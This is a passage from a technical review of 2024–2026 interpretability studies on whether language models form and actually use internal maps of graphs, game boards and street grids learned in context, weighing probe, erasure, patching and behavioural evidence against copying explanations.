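It is harder to tell a general procedure for trapping discs from a large collection of rules tied to particular squares. To separate them, researchers could remove from training every game in which one particular line makes a move on G1 legal, while keeping games with lines of the same shape elsewhere. A model with a general procedure should still handle the missing line, whereas one with a separate rule for each place should fail. The rare illegal predictions also offer evidence, since a model that relies on guesses should make most of its mistakes in positions where several guesses are wrong at once. Lin and colleagues proposed studying these mistakes, and also training smaller models, which would have less room to store separate rules.

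Signals that a move broke the rules are less useful for this purpose, because a collection of local rules could also produce them. *From States to Dynamics* reports that linear probes on Othello-GPT can tell apart moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing and moves made out of turn. But playing a square a second time repeats an earlier token, and a move that traps nothing matches none of the patterns that the neurons recognise.

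## The view that the structure is encoded but seldom used

On the third view, a graph's layout is present in the activations, but models can do little with it. A model can continue a walk by copying earlier steps, so success at that task is not evidence against this view. Lepori and colleagues therefore tested whether models could use the layout after the walk had ended.

In their terms, a representation is deployable in a given context if it affects the model's response there, and inert if it can only be decoded. A representation of a grid of words might be deployable for continuing a walk but inert when the model has to name the word two steps below another. It would then not be flexibly deployable, and in their view the model would have no in-context world model.

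### One walk in two places

In the first experiment, Lepori and colleagues used ordinary graph tracing but put the walk in one of two places. In the prefilled version, the walk was at the start of the model's reply, and the model continued it. In the instruction version, the walk was in the user's message, with a request to write the marker [ANSWER] and then the next word. Only a few tokens separated the end of the walk from the answer.

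Three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo-2-13B reliably gave a valid next word in the prefilled version but struggled in the instruction version. A worse layout can't explain the difference, because normalised Dirichlet energy and the correlation with graph distances were nearly the same in the two versions, and any small difference favoured the instruction version. For each model and graph, the researchers had also chosen the walk length at which the layout best matched the graph. Longer walks did not solve the problem.

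They conclude that the layout is largely inert, but copying could explain the result equally well. In the prefilled version, the model continues the walk directly, so if the walk ends in "city", an induction head can copy whatever came after "city" before. In the instruction version, the current token is the [ANSWER] marker, which never occurred in the walk, so the model first has to retrieve "city" as the last word and then look up its successors. If copying is the explanation, the layout was not producing the good predictions in the prefilled version either, which would be consistent with the second view as well as the third.

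### Two steps down

The second experiment used a new task, adaptive world modelling, in which the model has to apply a rule to the graph. Suppose the walk takes place on this grid:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | apple | bird | milk | sand |
| Row 2 | sun | plane | opera | car |
| Row 3 | math | egg | box | rock |
| Row 4 | lamp | fish | road | tree |

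The model sees only the walk, which might begin "apple bird plane egg box opera". After it come six pairs that follow the rule "two steps down":

apple → math, bird → egg, sand → rock, sun → lamp, plane → fish, car → tree.

The prompt then gives "milk", and the right answer is "box". The prompt does not mention a grid or state the rule. Because "milk" and "box" are not neighbours, copying the word that came after "milk" in the walk always gives a wrong answer.

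Lepori and colleagues tested grids and lines of 16 and 25 words with one-step and two-step rules, plus a three-step rule on the larger grid, using 1,000 random assignments of words in each case. All four models performed poorly. On the four-by-four grid, accuracy reached about 40% for both the one-step and the two-step rule, which the researchers count among the better results.

Even 40% is not far above what simple shortcuts can achieve. With a one-step rule, the answer is always a neighbour of the given word, so a model could pick one of its neighbours from the walk at random. The given word can be any of the 12 in the top three rows. Two of these have two neighbours, six have three and four have four, so the guess is right with probability

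(2 × 1/2 + 6 × 1/3 + 4 × 1/4) / 12 = 1/3.

On lines, the same strategy scores about 50%.

Elimination is another shortcut. In the example above, the six pairs and the word "milk" use up 13 of the 16 words. Only "opera", "box" and "road" remain, so a model that avoids repeating words has a one-in-three chance of answering correctly without using the walk. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) worked out this baseline for the two-step rule in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*.

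A model could also combine the two shortcuts by choosing a neighbour that has not yet appeared as an answer. For the one-step rule, where the prompt contains ten of the 12 possible pairs, this would be right about 60% of the time. The models scored well below that, although the strategy needs only copying and elimination, so their failure may not be specific to using a map.

### When the prompt states the coordinates

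A model could fail at this task because it cannot work out the rule from the pairs, even if it has a perfect map of the grid. To check this, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list of each word's coordinates, such as 0 0 for "city". Accuracy varied between models but was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the four-by-four grid with both rules. So at least some of them could infer a rule of this kind when they were given the positions. This is consistent with the scrambled weeks result, where large models also used an order that the prompt stated explicitly.

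The researchers then looked for the layout in the word pairs. They computed normalised Dirichlet energy for words in the last part of the walk and for the same words in the pairs, then divided the second value by the first. A ratio above 1 means the layout matches the graph less well in the pairs than in the walk. They found that the match was weaker in the pairs. For example, "apple" might be close to "bird" and "sun" in the walk, but less so in "apple → math". They take this as evidence that the model does not carry the layout over to the new task.

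One would also expect this finding if previous-token heads produce the map by mixing neighbours. In the pairs, the token before each word is part of a label such as "Input:", not a neighbour, so this source of the layout disappears. A weak layout in the pairs also doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the map, since the final token can still attend directly to the words in the walk.

### A map that forms too late

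*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes a general limit that could explain why a model might form a layout but be unable to use it. If a model works something out in layer 20 at one word, the result is available to later words only from layer 21 onwards, as with the earlier boards in Othello-GPT.

Their example is a man who takes a fishing pole to "the bank". The model's deep layers come to represent this as a river bank. But when the model is later asked whether the man will find a cash machine there, its early layers still represent the bank as a financial institution, and it answers incorrectly.

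Graph layouts also show up most clearly in late layers. By the time the layout is available at a word in the pairs, the model may have too few layers left to infer the rule and apply it. Lepori and colleagues suggest that making the layout available to earlier layers might help, but they did not try it. Copying late-layer activations from the walk into early layers at the pairs would test this directly.

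### Models that reason in writing

Written reasoning offers a way around this limit because every word the model writes becomes input to its first layer. Lepori and colleagues tested four models that reason before answering: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. They gave each one a walk of 1,500 tokens or, for the lines, 1,500 pairs of neighbours. The Gemini models could write up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning, while the GPT-5 models set their own length.

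Several did much better than the smaller models on lines, with both one-step and two-step rules, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. This is probably because a line leaves fewer options. At most two words on a line lie exactly two steps from the given one, and a model can find them by joining two pairs of neighbours. In the four-by-four task, between three and six words lie two steps away, and the model has to know which of them is straight below.

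When the prompt stated the coordinates, both Gemini models were almost always right, so they could infer the rule. The researchers also asked them to describe the structure behind a walk and had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether each description mentioned a grid of the right size. Both models usually passed. This test was lenient because a description could pass with every word in the wrong place, and a model could guess a four-by-four grid by counting 16 different words. Telling the models the grid's size, and that the pairs linked one position to another, improved their answers to the main task but did not make them perfect.

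All of these models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did fairly well on the simpler task of predicting the next word after an instruction, particularly on grids. So the failure in the first experiment is not general to transformers. Flash often did better when the researchers turned its reasoning off, especially on lines, whereas Pro usually did worse with its reasoning cut to 128 tokens. Lepori and colleagues speculate that, without written reasoning, Flash has to rely on its activations and can use them in this narrow setting. If so, Flash makes more use of the layout than the smaller models do.

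OpenAI and Google have since replaced all four models. In September 2026, Matsutani and colleagues reported results for a two-step rule on GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. GPT-6.1-Terra was right more than 80% of the time when the prompt began with 32 solved examples from other word arrangements. The researchers set reasoning to "low" for Gemini and turned it off for the others, with replies limited to 16 tokens. The newer models therefore produced these scores with almost no written reasoning, and the results don't show how well they would do on grids if they could reason at length.

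### Guessing the rule and using the map

Stating the rule in the prompt would make the task a cleaner test of map use, but this isn't possible because a walk does not determine which way is down. Matsutani and colleagues explain that rotating or mirroring the grid changes the directions but leaves all the edges the same. The model therefore has to infer the direction from the pairs.

This weakens the control with stated coordinates. Coordinates fix the directions in advance and turn "two steps down" into adding 2 to the first number. A model that can do this addition may still fail to recognise the same rule in a layout without numbered rows, even if it can use that layout for other purposes. Lepori and colleagues did not ask questions about distance, which would avoid this problem because rotating the grid doesn't change how many steps separate "milk" from "box". A model could also answer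 them without inferring any rule.

A model might also fail to connect the pairs with the walk. The researchers addressed this with a prompt that contained three rounds, each with a 500-word walk on the same five-by-five grid and three pairs that followed the same rule. Accuracy remained poor, but three rounds may be too few, given how much GPT-6.1-Terra benefited from 32 examples. The poor scores thus show that models seldom complete the whole task unaided, but they are weaker evidence about which part fails.

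### From wrong answers to inert representations

Similar gaps between activations and answers appear outside graphs. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) compares how well language models, and probes trained on their activations, identify which of eight geometric constraints applies to an example. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers scored between 0.14 and 0.38, even after a correction for their preference for certain labels. The probes scored 0.35 to 0.56 higher. But a probe learns the eight categories from many labelled examples, which gives it an advantage over a model that sees few or none.

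*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) uses a counterexample to show that such a gap doesn't prove the model has discarded the information. Suppose the right answer is either 0 or 1. A model always gives answer 0 a score of 0, and gives answer 1 a score of −1 when 1 is right and −2 when it is wrong, so it picks 0 every time. A probe on its activations could give the right answer every time the model errs, but so could a probe on its final scores, because the information reaches those scores without changing which answer ranks first.

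They tested whether Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, loses information between its last activations and its answer scores. The prompts assigned tasks to named items and later asked for one of them. On 193 trials that the trained model got wrong, a decoder reading the last activations found the right task 14% of the time, and one reading the model's scores for the possible answers found it 18% of the time. They found no sign that the activations held more information than the scores.

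The claim that an encoded graph does not affect a model's answers is causal, so interventions are better evidence for it than wrong answers. Matsutani and colleagues trained probes to place linked words close together, then erased the probes' directions from the representation of every word in the walk. For comparison, they erased equally large random components. On the four-by-four grid, with no solved examples in the prompt, erasing the graph lowered the log probability of the right answer by 0.12 in the smallest Qwen3 model they tested, while random erasure lowered it by 0.22. Across three models and five graphs, erasing the graph did less damage than random erasure in 14 of 15 cases.

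This result supports the third view more directly than the original experiments do, although the erasure was incomplete. After 20 rounds of erasure in the same small model, a new probe could still tell linked pairs from unlinked ones with a score of 0.70, down from 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The walks were also only 48 to 80 words long, and longer walks might have produced a layout that mattered more.

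*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) provides evidence against this view. Each node of a hidden four-by-four grid had four words, and each visit to the node produced one of them at random. The prompt left out certain pairs of words whose nodes were linked, but the model could still infer those transitions. Copying exact successors cannot explain this. A looser form of copying could, if words from the same node had come to have similar activations, but then the structure learned from the prompt would be affecting the predictions. The model was still continuing a walk, so the result doesn't show that it could use the grid for a different task.

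## Does removing or swapping the structure change the predictions?

If a model relies on its map of a graph, erasing the map should make its predictions worse, and replacing it with the map of another graph should make the model predict that graph's moves. If the map is a by-product of copying, neither edit should affect the predictions, provided it leaves intact whatever the copying needs, which is hard to ensure. Three studies from 2026 made such edits in language models that had learned graphs from random walks, and all three found effects.

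### Erasing the grid

Ransome erased the grid of 16 words from Llama-3.1-8B. Because the plane that holds the grid varies a little from one walk to the next, he ran the experiment ten times, took the first two components from each run, and looked for the directions that these 20 had in common. Three directions accounted for 93.3% of their variation. He removed those three from the activations during ten walks of 1,500 words and measured the probability that the model gave to valid neighbours:

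| Directions erased | Probability of a valid neighbour |
|---|---|
| None | 89.4% |
| Three random ones | 89.7% |
| The three that hold the grid | 69.5% |

Guessing would score 18.8%, so the model kept about 72% of its advantage over chance. Ransome suggests that other subspaces may hold similar layouts, or that this one has dimensions he did not erase.

The random control is weaker than it looks because three random directions out of 4,096 contain, on average, less than a thousandth of an activation's squared length, so erasing them changes almost nothing. Ransome's three are among the directions in which the words differ most, so erasing them is a larger edit. The control shows that removing three directions isn't harmful in itself. It doesn't show that an equally large edit to other directions would have been harmless.

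Ransome also erased the subspace after removing attention heads, to test whether the subspace contains only what those heads write to it. If so, the erasure should make no further difference. With the top two "copy heads" removed, the combined drop in score was roughly the sum of the separate drops. With the top 32 removed, the model scored 28%, and erasing the subspace as well lowered that to 20%. Ransome infers that other parts of the model also write to the subspace, and that the layout is "a significant part (but not all)" of how the heads contribute.

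Ransome's scores for the copy heads are close to those for previous-token heads in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. He attributes the loss of the grid in that post to the removal of induction heads, but only removing previous-token heads broke it. This affects how to interpret his result, because the previous-token heads that, according to Arditi, produce the grid also write the "preceded by apple" marks that induction heads use. Erasing the directions in which the words differ most could make the marks for "apple" and "bird" harder to tell apart, and the lookup would then fail more often even if the model never used the arrangement of the words.

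The fall from 28% to 20% supports the same conclusion. If Ransome's 32 heads are previous-token heads, removing them should already have destroyed the visible grid, yet erasing the subspace still took away most of the remaining advantage over chance. The subspace must then contain something useful besides the grid, and the identity of the words is an obvious candidate. Ransome's result is therefore evidence that these directions affect the predictions, but it doesn't show that the model uses them as a map.

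### A grid and a ring in the same prompt

Swapping one graph for another is a more specific test than erasing it, because erasure can only make predictions worse, while the predictions after a swap should fit the new graph. Kowalyshyn and colleagues prepared for such a swap by giving Llama-3.1-8B prompts that switched between two graphs, a four-by-four grid and a ring of 16 words. They built each prompt from 100-token segments, drawing each segment from the ring with probability ρ and otherwise from the grid.

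They first asked whether the model's accuracy rises as it would for a reasoner who starts out sceptical of a graph and gradually comes to believe in it. For a prompt of N tokens they fitted the curve

p(N) = p₀ + (q − p₀) σ(b + γN¹⁻ᵅ),

where p₀ and q are the accuracy before and after the rise, γ is the strength of the evidence, α makes later evidence count for less, and σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1. The number b is the initial bias, and the more negative it is, the longer the rise takes to begin. They assumed that it depends on how complicated the graph is:

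b = b₀ − λC.

Here C is the length in bits of a list of the graph's edges, at 4 bits per edge. C is 96 for the grid, which has 24 edges, and 64 for the ring, which has 16. The fitted λ was positive, so the model needed more evidence for the grid than for the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that induction heads would collect transitions at the same rate on any graph, so λ would be about zero.

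With only two graphs, though, b₀ and λ are two numbers fitted to two biases, so a positive λ means only that the bias against the grid was stronger. Any difference between the graphs could be the cause. For example, a model that only copies should find a usable earlier example sooner on the ring, where the current word matches the one two steps earlier half the time, compared with a third of the time on the grid.

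### Why two layouts don't rule out mixing

When the grid and the ring used the same 16 words in equal proportions, Kowalyshyn and colleagues found both layouts in the activations, in orthogonal subspaces. They argue that a circuit that collects local transitions would have produced one blended layout.

A small example shows that blending can produce exactly this pattern. Take ten words on a ring, and a second ring that links each word to the one three places further on. Start with random vectors, and add to each word's vector an average of its neighbours, with a weight of 0.6 on those from the first ring and 0.4 on those from the second. As with a single ring, the mixing rescales each wave pattern around the first ring. Pattern k is now multiplied by

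1 + 0.6 cos(2πk/10) + 0.4 cos(6πk/10).

| Pattern k | Variance after mixing | What it draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 | the first ring |
| 2 | 0.74 | neither ring in order |
| 3 | 1.30 | the second ring |
| 4 | 0.41 | neither ring in order |
| 5 | 0 | nothing |

The first two principal components show the first ring as a circle, and the next two show the second. One round of averaging over a mixture of neighbours produced these two separate layouts, with no step that works out which graph is which. The layouts are at right angles because principal components are, by construction. The double layout in Llama is real, but it fits the copying account as well as the account in which the model infers two graphs.

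The energy measurements don't help either. Kowalyshyn and colleagues divide the Dirichlet energy by the spread of the words around their mean, giving more weight to words with more links. As the prompt grew to 1,400 tokens, the ring became clear in the plots, but the energy went from 0.785 to 0.828, even though a better fit should have lowered it. They describe this as the geometry and the accuracy changing together. The second value has an uncertainty of 0.076, so the safest reading is that the energy did not change. Placing the words on the ring at random would give 16/15, or about 1.07, so neighbours were somewhat closer than chance throughout. The ring may have become clearer in two dimensions without lowering the total energy, because the energy also counts thousands of other dimensions.

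### Patching from one graph to the other

For the swap itself, Kowalyshyn and colleagues made 200 pairs of prompts, each with a grid walk and a ring walk of 1,400 tokens that ended on the same word. They scored the model's preference by taking the average score of the word's neighbours on the grid and subtracting the average for its neighbours on the ring. Then they ran the ring prompt, replaced the activation at the last word with the one from the grid prompt, and computed

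effect = (patched − ring) / (grid − ring).

If the preference is +4 after the grid prompt and −4 after the ring prompt, a patch that brings the second to +2.88 has an effect of 0.86. They also scored separately the grid neighbours whose link to the last word never appeared in the ring prompt:

| Patch after layer | Effect | Preference for links absent from the ring prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 | −2.81 |
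| 26 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 2.00 |

These effects are large, but a late patch at the last position would produce them however the model had reached its prediction. After layer 30, Llama has hardly any computation left, and the activation at the last word contains a nearly finished prediction, which the patch transfers to the other run. If induction heads in the grid run had already retrieved the words that followed the current one, the patch would transfer those too.

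The test with absent links doesn't rule out copying. The links were absent from the ring prompt, but the activation came from the grid prompt, where a walk of 1,400 steps crosses each of the 24 edges about 58 times on average. The model could have copied the links there. To exclude copying, the links would have to be missing from both prompts.

Steering gives better evidence for a general signal about the graph. The team averaged activations separately over 1,000 grid prompts and 1,000 ring prompts, then added the difference between the two averages to the activation at the last word of new ring prompts. At five times its natural strength, this difference vector recovered 0.449 of the preference for the grid. A random vector of the same length recovered 0.019, and one computed from shuffled labels recovered −0.006. Subtracting the difference vector moved predictions the other way. The same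 vector worked across many prompts, so it can't be a list of successors copied for one particular word.

At its natural strength the vector recovered only 0.087, so the typical difference between grid and ring prompts has a small effect by itself. The predictions for absent links were also hard to change. The preference is the difference between two scores, so it rises when the ring neighbours' score falls, even if the grid neighbours' score stays the same. A vector that weakens the influence of recent ring steps could therefore raise the preference without providing information about where the words lie on the grid. Reporting the two scores separately would show whether this happened.

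Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that induction and a representation of the graph work in parallel. They may be right, but the steering result supports this much more than the patching result does, and it concerns which graph the model is using rather than which nodes in that graph are connected.

### Learning from examples on other graphs

When the task is to continue a walk, copying can always explain the model's predictions. Matsutani and colleagues instead studied adaptive world modelling, in which copying a single successor gives a wrong answer. They used the rule "two steps right" and put up to 32 solved examples before the question. Each example had its own walk and its own pairs, with the words in new places, so none contained the answer.

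The examples improved accuracy in nine models from seven families. They helped even when they came from graphs of other shapes, such as triangular grids or a torus (a grid whose opposite edges join) for a question about a square grid. Examples with only the walks or only the pairs helped much less. A model that fails without examples may therefore still be able to do the task.

To find out whether the examples improved the map, the researchers trained a probe that draws one. It maps each word's activation h to a point z = Wᵀh in two dimensions and estimates the probability that words u and v are linked as

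p = σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²),

where training sets W and β. If β is 1.5, two points at distance 1 get a probability of 0.62, and two at opposite corners of a unit square get 0.38. For the torus, which doesn't fit in a plane, they used four dimensions.

The probe's score is the chance that it places a random linked pair of nodes closer together than a random unlinked pair, where 0.5 is guessing. In Qwen3-4B on the four-by-four grid, the score at layer 20 was 0.78 without examples and 0.76 with 16. Normalised Dirichlet energy also stayed flat. Accuracy on the task rose, while the map of the walk remained about as readable.

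### A map that moves

What did change was where in the activations the map lay. A probe trained on prompts without examples did worse on prompts with 16 than a probe trained on the latter:

| Layer | Trained and tested with 16 examples | Trained with none, tested with 16 | Overlap, none and 16 | Overlap, 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
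| 36 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.88 |

Overlap measures how closely two probes' planes coincide, from 0 for planes at right angles to 1 for identical planes. In the last layer, the plane for prompts with no examples overlaps little with the plane for prompts with 16, but adding another 16 examples hardly moves it. The words stay in almost the same arrangement relative to one another throughout, so the map appears to keep its shape as it moves. A probe fitted to one kind of prompt can therefore miss much of the map in another.

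Matsutani and colleagues also measured the shift in the average activation and found it almost at right angles to the map. This is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway, but the researchers also rely on the probes' failure to transfer. They conclude that the examples move the map to where later layers can read it more easily. The map's move and the rise in accuracy do occur together, but no one has yet moved the map directly. One could rotate the activations from a prompt without examples into the plane used after 16 examples and see whether accuracy improves.

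Other measurements fit their account. With more examples, the model attends relatively more to the walk and less to the pairs when it answers. The words in the pairs also match the graph better, whereas Lepori and colleagues had found only a weak match.

Part of the probe results may have a simpler explanation. Linked words tend to occur near each other in a short walk, so a probe could partly be detecting where each word occurs in the prompt. Adding examples moves the final walk further into the prompt, which might also make such a probe less accurate. The study's random-vector baseline doesn't test for this. A classifier that sees only the words' positions in the prompt would provide a suitable test by setting a minimum score for the probe to beat, similar to the one Garg proposed for Othello.

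### Twenty rounds of erasure

To test whether the examples make the model rely more on the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased it. With h̄ as the average over all the words and Π as the projection onto the probe's subspace, the edit is

h ← h − Π(h − h̄),

which moves every word to the same point on the map and leaves the other directions alone. They applied it at every layer and every occurrence of a word in the final walk, and repeated it for 20 rounds with a new probe each time. Unlike Ransome, they matched the random edits to the size of the real ones.

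With 16 examples, erasing the map did more damage than random erasure in 9 of 15 combinations of model and graph, compared with 1 of 15 without examples. The gap between the two kinds of erasure moved in the map's favour in all 15, and significantly so in 12. The averages over all 15 show where the change came from:

| Average drop in log probability of the right answer | No examples | 16 examples |
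|---|---|---|
| Map erased | 0.085 | 0.083 |
| Random directions erased | 0.176 | 0.062 |

Erasing the map did about as much damage as before, lowering the probability of the right answer by roughly 8%. The damage from random erasure shrank by almost two thirds and fell in all 15 combinations, whereas the damage from erasing the map rose in 8 and fell in 7.

Matsutani and colleagues treat random erasure as a measure of general disturbance, and if that holds, the gap is the right quantity to examine. The examples made the model more robust to arbitrary edits but not to losing the map. The figures are equally consistent with a model that depends on the map no more than before. The researchers also note that random directions don't control for other information the task needs. As in the runs without examples, much of the graph remained readable after the erasure, so the edit may understate how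 much the model uses the map.

### How much elimination explains

Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that elimination accounts for a large part of the improvement. Elimination leaves three candidates on the four-by-four grid. The models chose one of those three more often when given more examples, which requires no knowledge of the graph.

Shuffling the final walk tests how much of the improvement depends on the graph, because it destroys the links but keeps the list of words. The Qwen3 models were almost as accurate with a shuffled walk as with a real one, so most of their improvement didn't depend on the graph. The main erasure experiment used these same models, which may be why erasing the map affected them so little.

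The larger commercial models (GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus), however, did clearly better with the real walk. When they picked one of the three remaining words, they were right well over a third of the time, and their accuracy rose with more examples. Elimination alone can't explain that. These results are the best evidence that models use the graph in this task, but no one has run the causal test on these models. Their developers don't release the weights, so outside researchers can't edit their activations.

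### An edit that copying could not imitate

Those who think models use their maps can cite real effects in all three studies. But none of the edits separates the arrangement of the words from other information in the same activations, such as which word is which or which words have followed it. Swapping one weekday for another had the same weakness. Defenders of the copying account can accept all these effects if they concede that the layout's directions affect the predictions. They have more trouble explaining the commercial models' results on "two steps right", which would require at least a chain of lookups and some way of choosing a direction. The results without examples still fit the view that models seldom use the map, but that view now has to be limited to something closer to prompts that give the model no practice.

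A better experiment would transfer only the layout from one prompt to another, and the method exists. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, studied models that name a thing from its description after a few examples. They found a subspace that held relations between the concepts, and measured the offset between two concepts under one set of examples. They then rotated the offset to fit the subspace under another set and added it there:

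h ← h + W′QΔ,

where Δ is the offset in the first subspace, Q the rotation, and W′ the map from the second subspace back to the full activation. If the model uses these relations, its answer should shift from one concept to the other. Xu and colleagues report that both the subspace and the relations inside it affect the answers. Their rotation would suit graphs well, since the layout's directions change with the words' positions and with the number of examples.

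The experiment should use prompts in which the model predicts links it has never seen. The hidden grid with four words per node meets this condition, because models inferred some of the transitions that the prompt left out. Researchers could write two prompts with the same words in different places on the grid, then choose a link that exists on only one of the grids and that neither walk crosses. They would transfer that grid's layout into the model's activations on the other prompt. They would have to make this edit at the words of the walk, in layers before the model retrieves a successor, so that it doesn't carry over a finished answer. Equally large edits in other directions that distinguish the words would serve as the control.

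If the model then predicts the unseen neighbour, exact copying can't be the reason, because neither prompt contains that pair. Looser copying could explain the change only if it used structure learned from the walk. If the prediction doesn't change, even though the unedited model infers such links, the layout is probably a by-product. The same edit could also be tested with a different question, such as whether two words are one step apart or two. If the model's next word matches the new layout but its answer to that question doesn't, its map works only for continuing the walk, as Lepori and colleagues suspect.

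## Does the model hold one consistent map?

A model can get almost every move right without having one coherent map. Most edits to Othello-GPT and to the word graphs were scored only on the next move, and a model that relied on many partial maps could do well on that test. A model with a single map should also pass a stricter test. It should allow a taxi the same onward routes from a junction whichever way the taxi arrived, because the streets ahead are the same.

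### Two ways to lose track of a street

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this idea into two tests. Suppose a taxi on a street grid can get from a station to the market by driving one block east and then one block north, or one block north and then one block east. If a model allows "north, north" after one of these histories but not the other, it is treating the market as two places. This is a compression error, because the model has failed to compress the two histories into one state.

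The opposite mistake is to treat two places as one. Suppose there is a park two blocks east of the station. Streets run north from both the park and the market, but the park's street ends after one block. "North" is legal from both places, so checking only the next turn can't show whether the model tracks the taxi's location. "North, north" is legal only from the market, and a model that allows it from both places has made a distinction error.

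More formally, let L(s) be the set of continuations that the model accepts after history s, meaning that it gives every step a probability above 1%. Compression requires

L(s₁) = L(s₂)

whenever s₁ and s₂ end in the same state. For histories that end in different states, Vafa and colleagues compare the continuations that separate the two states on the real map with those that separate them according to the model. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that are right, and recall is the share of the real ones that the model finds.

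A variant of Connect 4 shows that a program can score high on next moves while ignoring the board. The board has seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, and the program picks a column at random every time. Its move is legal in more than 99% of positions. The program would also pass the compression test, since it does the same thing after every history, but for the same reason its distinction recall is zero.

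### The taxi map

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on routes through Manhattan, a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and one from random walks:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
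|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Between 96% and 99% of the models' routes for new pairs of start and destination were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. But on the compression metric, it hardly ever treated two routes to the same intersection as equivalent.

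The researchers then drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not follow a real one. The map still had streets labelled north-west that headed east, and others that would need bridges to cross neighbouring streets. When the team inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors are not just random. The model's map exaggerates how often these errors occur on ordinary trips, because the team chose starts and destinations at random across the city, and about a fifth of the routes between these unusual pairs were invalid.

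To find out whether the faults matter, Vafa and colleagues forced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one and let the model carry on. The table shows how many routes were still valid:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

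The model trained on shortest routes evidently depends on staying on familiar routes. The model trained on random walks performs very well on unfamiliar routes, even though its compression score is only 0.50.

That score is weaker evidence against a consistent map than it seems. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories and counted the pair as a failure if the model accepted even one turn after one history but rejected it after the other. If each continuation had 40 turns, a pair would have to pass 1,200 checks, and a model that failed one check in 1,700 at random would fail on about half the pairs. When they compared only the next turn, the random-walk model scored 1.00.

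Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, also object that the probability threshold is arbitrary. A legal turn with a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other would count as an error, although the two predictions are almost the same.

### Random games and expert games

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random legal games and the other on championship games. Without detours, both made only legal moves.

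| Trained on | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% of moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |

Researchers have read and edited the board representation in models of the kind trained on random games, so for this version the behavioural tests and the edits agree. Random games also reach many positions that experts avoid, so training on them favours learning the rules over learning familiar openings.

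The zero for championship games is harder to interpret. Different openings can reveal something about the players, and Karvonen's chess models did estimate players' skill. A model could therefore predict more accurately by giving different moves for the same board, depending on the opening. But this doesn't explain the illegal moves the model made after detours.

Balogh and Jelasity's results suggest that training on random games is not a complete remedy. They trained 24 chess models and had each play Black against an adversary that chose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. On ordinary test games, the models with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. Yet the adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a model trained on 10 million random games. Against one trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in about 38% of games, or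 86% when the game began with 60 random moves. None of the 24 models followed the rules reliably. Because the adversary looks for the worst case, its success rates don't measure how often the models fail in normal play.

### A correct board and an illegal move

Behavioural tests can also miss structure that a probe would find. In another of Balogh and Jelasity's attacks, the adversary chose moves to make the board decoded by a probe as inaccurate as possible. When the model trained on 10 million random games replied with an illegal move, that move was legal on the decoded board only 14% of the time. So in most of these failures, the model played an illegal move even though its activations contained enough information about the board to rule it out.

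Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board representation has little causal effect on most of their models' predictions. But they read the board from the last layer, where almost no computation remains. A model could have used the board in earlier layers, and the board could still be readable in the last layer without affecting the output any further. The successful edits to Othello-GPT began in earlier layers.

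### How Othello-GPT responds to illegal moves

To track a game, a model needs the rules for how the board changes as well as the current position. *From States to Dynamics* looks for these rules in Othello-GPT by changing one move in a game and comparing the activations. In one comparison, one of two legal moves flipped a particular disc and the other did not. Across 1,000 such pairs, the probe's reading of that disc differed by about 14 logits (units of log odds), a very large gap. The encoded board therefore changes as the flipping rule requires.

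In other games the replacement move was illegal. A linear probe on the activation at that move distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. When the probe was also used to classify which rule was broken, its accuracy was 78%, against 25% for guessing. It was least accurate on moves to occupied squares, even though most such moves repeat an earlier token.

The study also tried to detect violations without labelled examples. It measured how far the activation z moves from one game move to the next,

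dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖,

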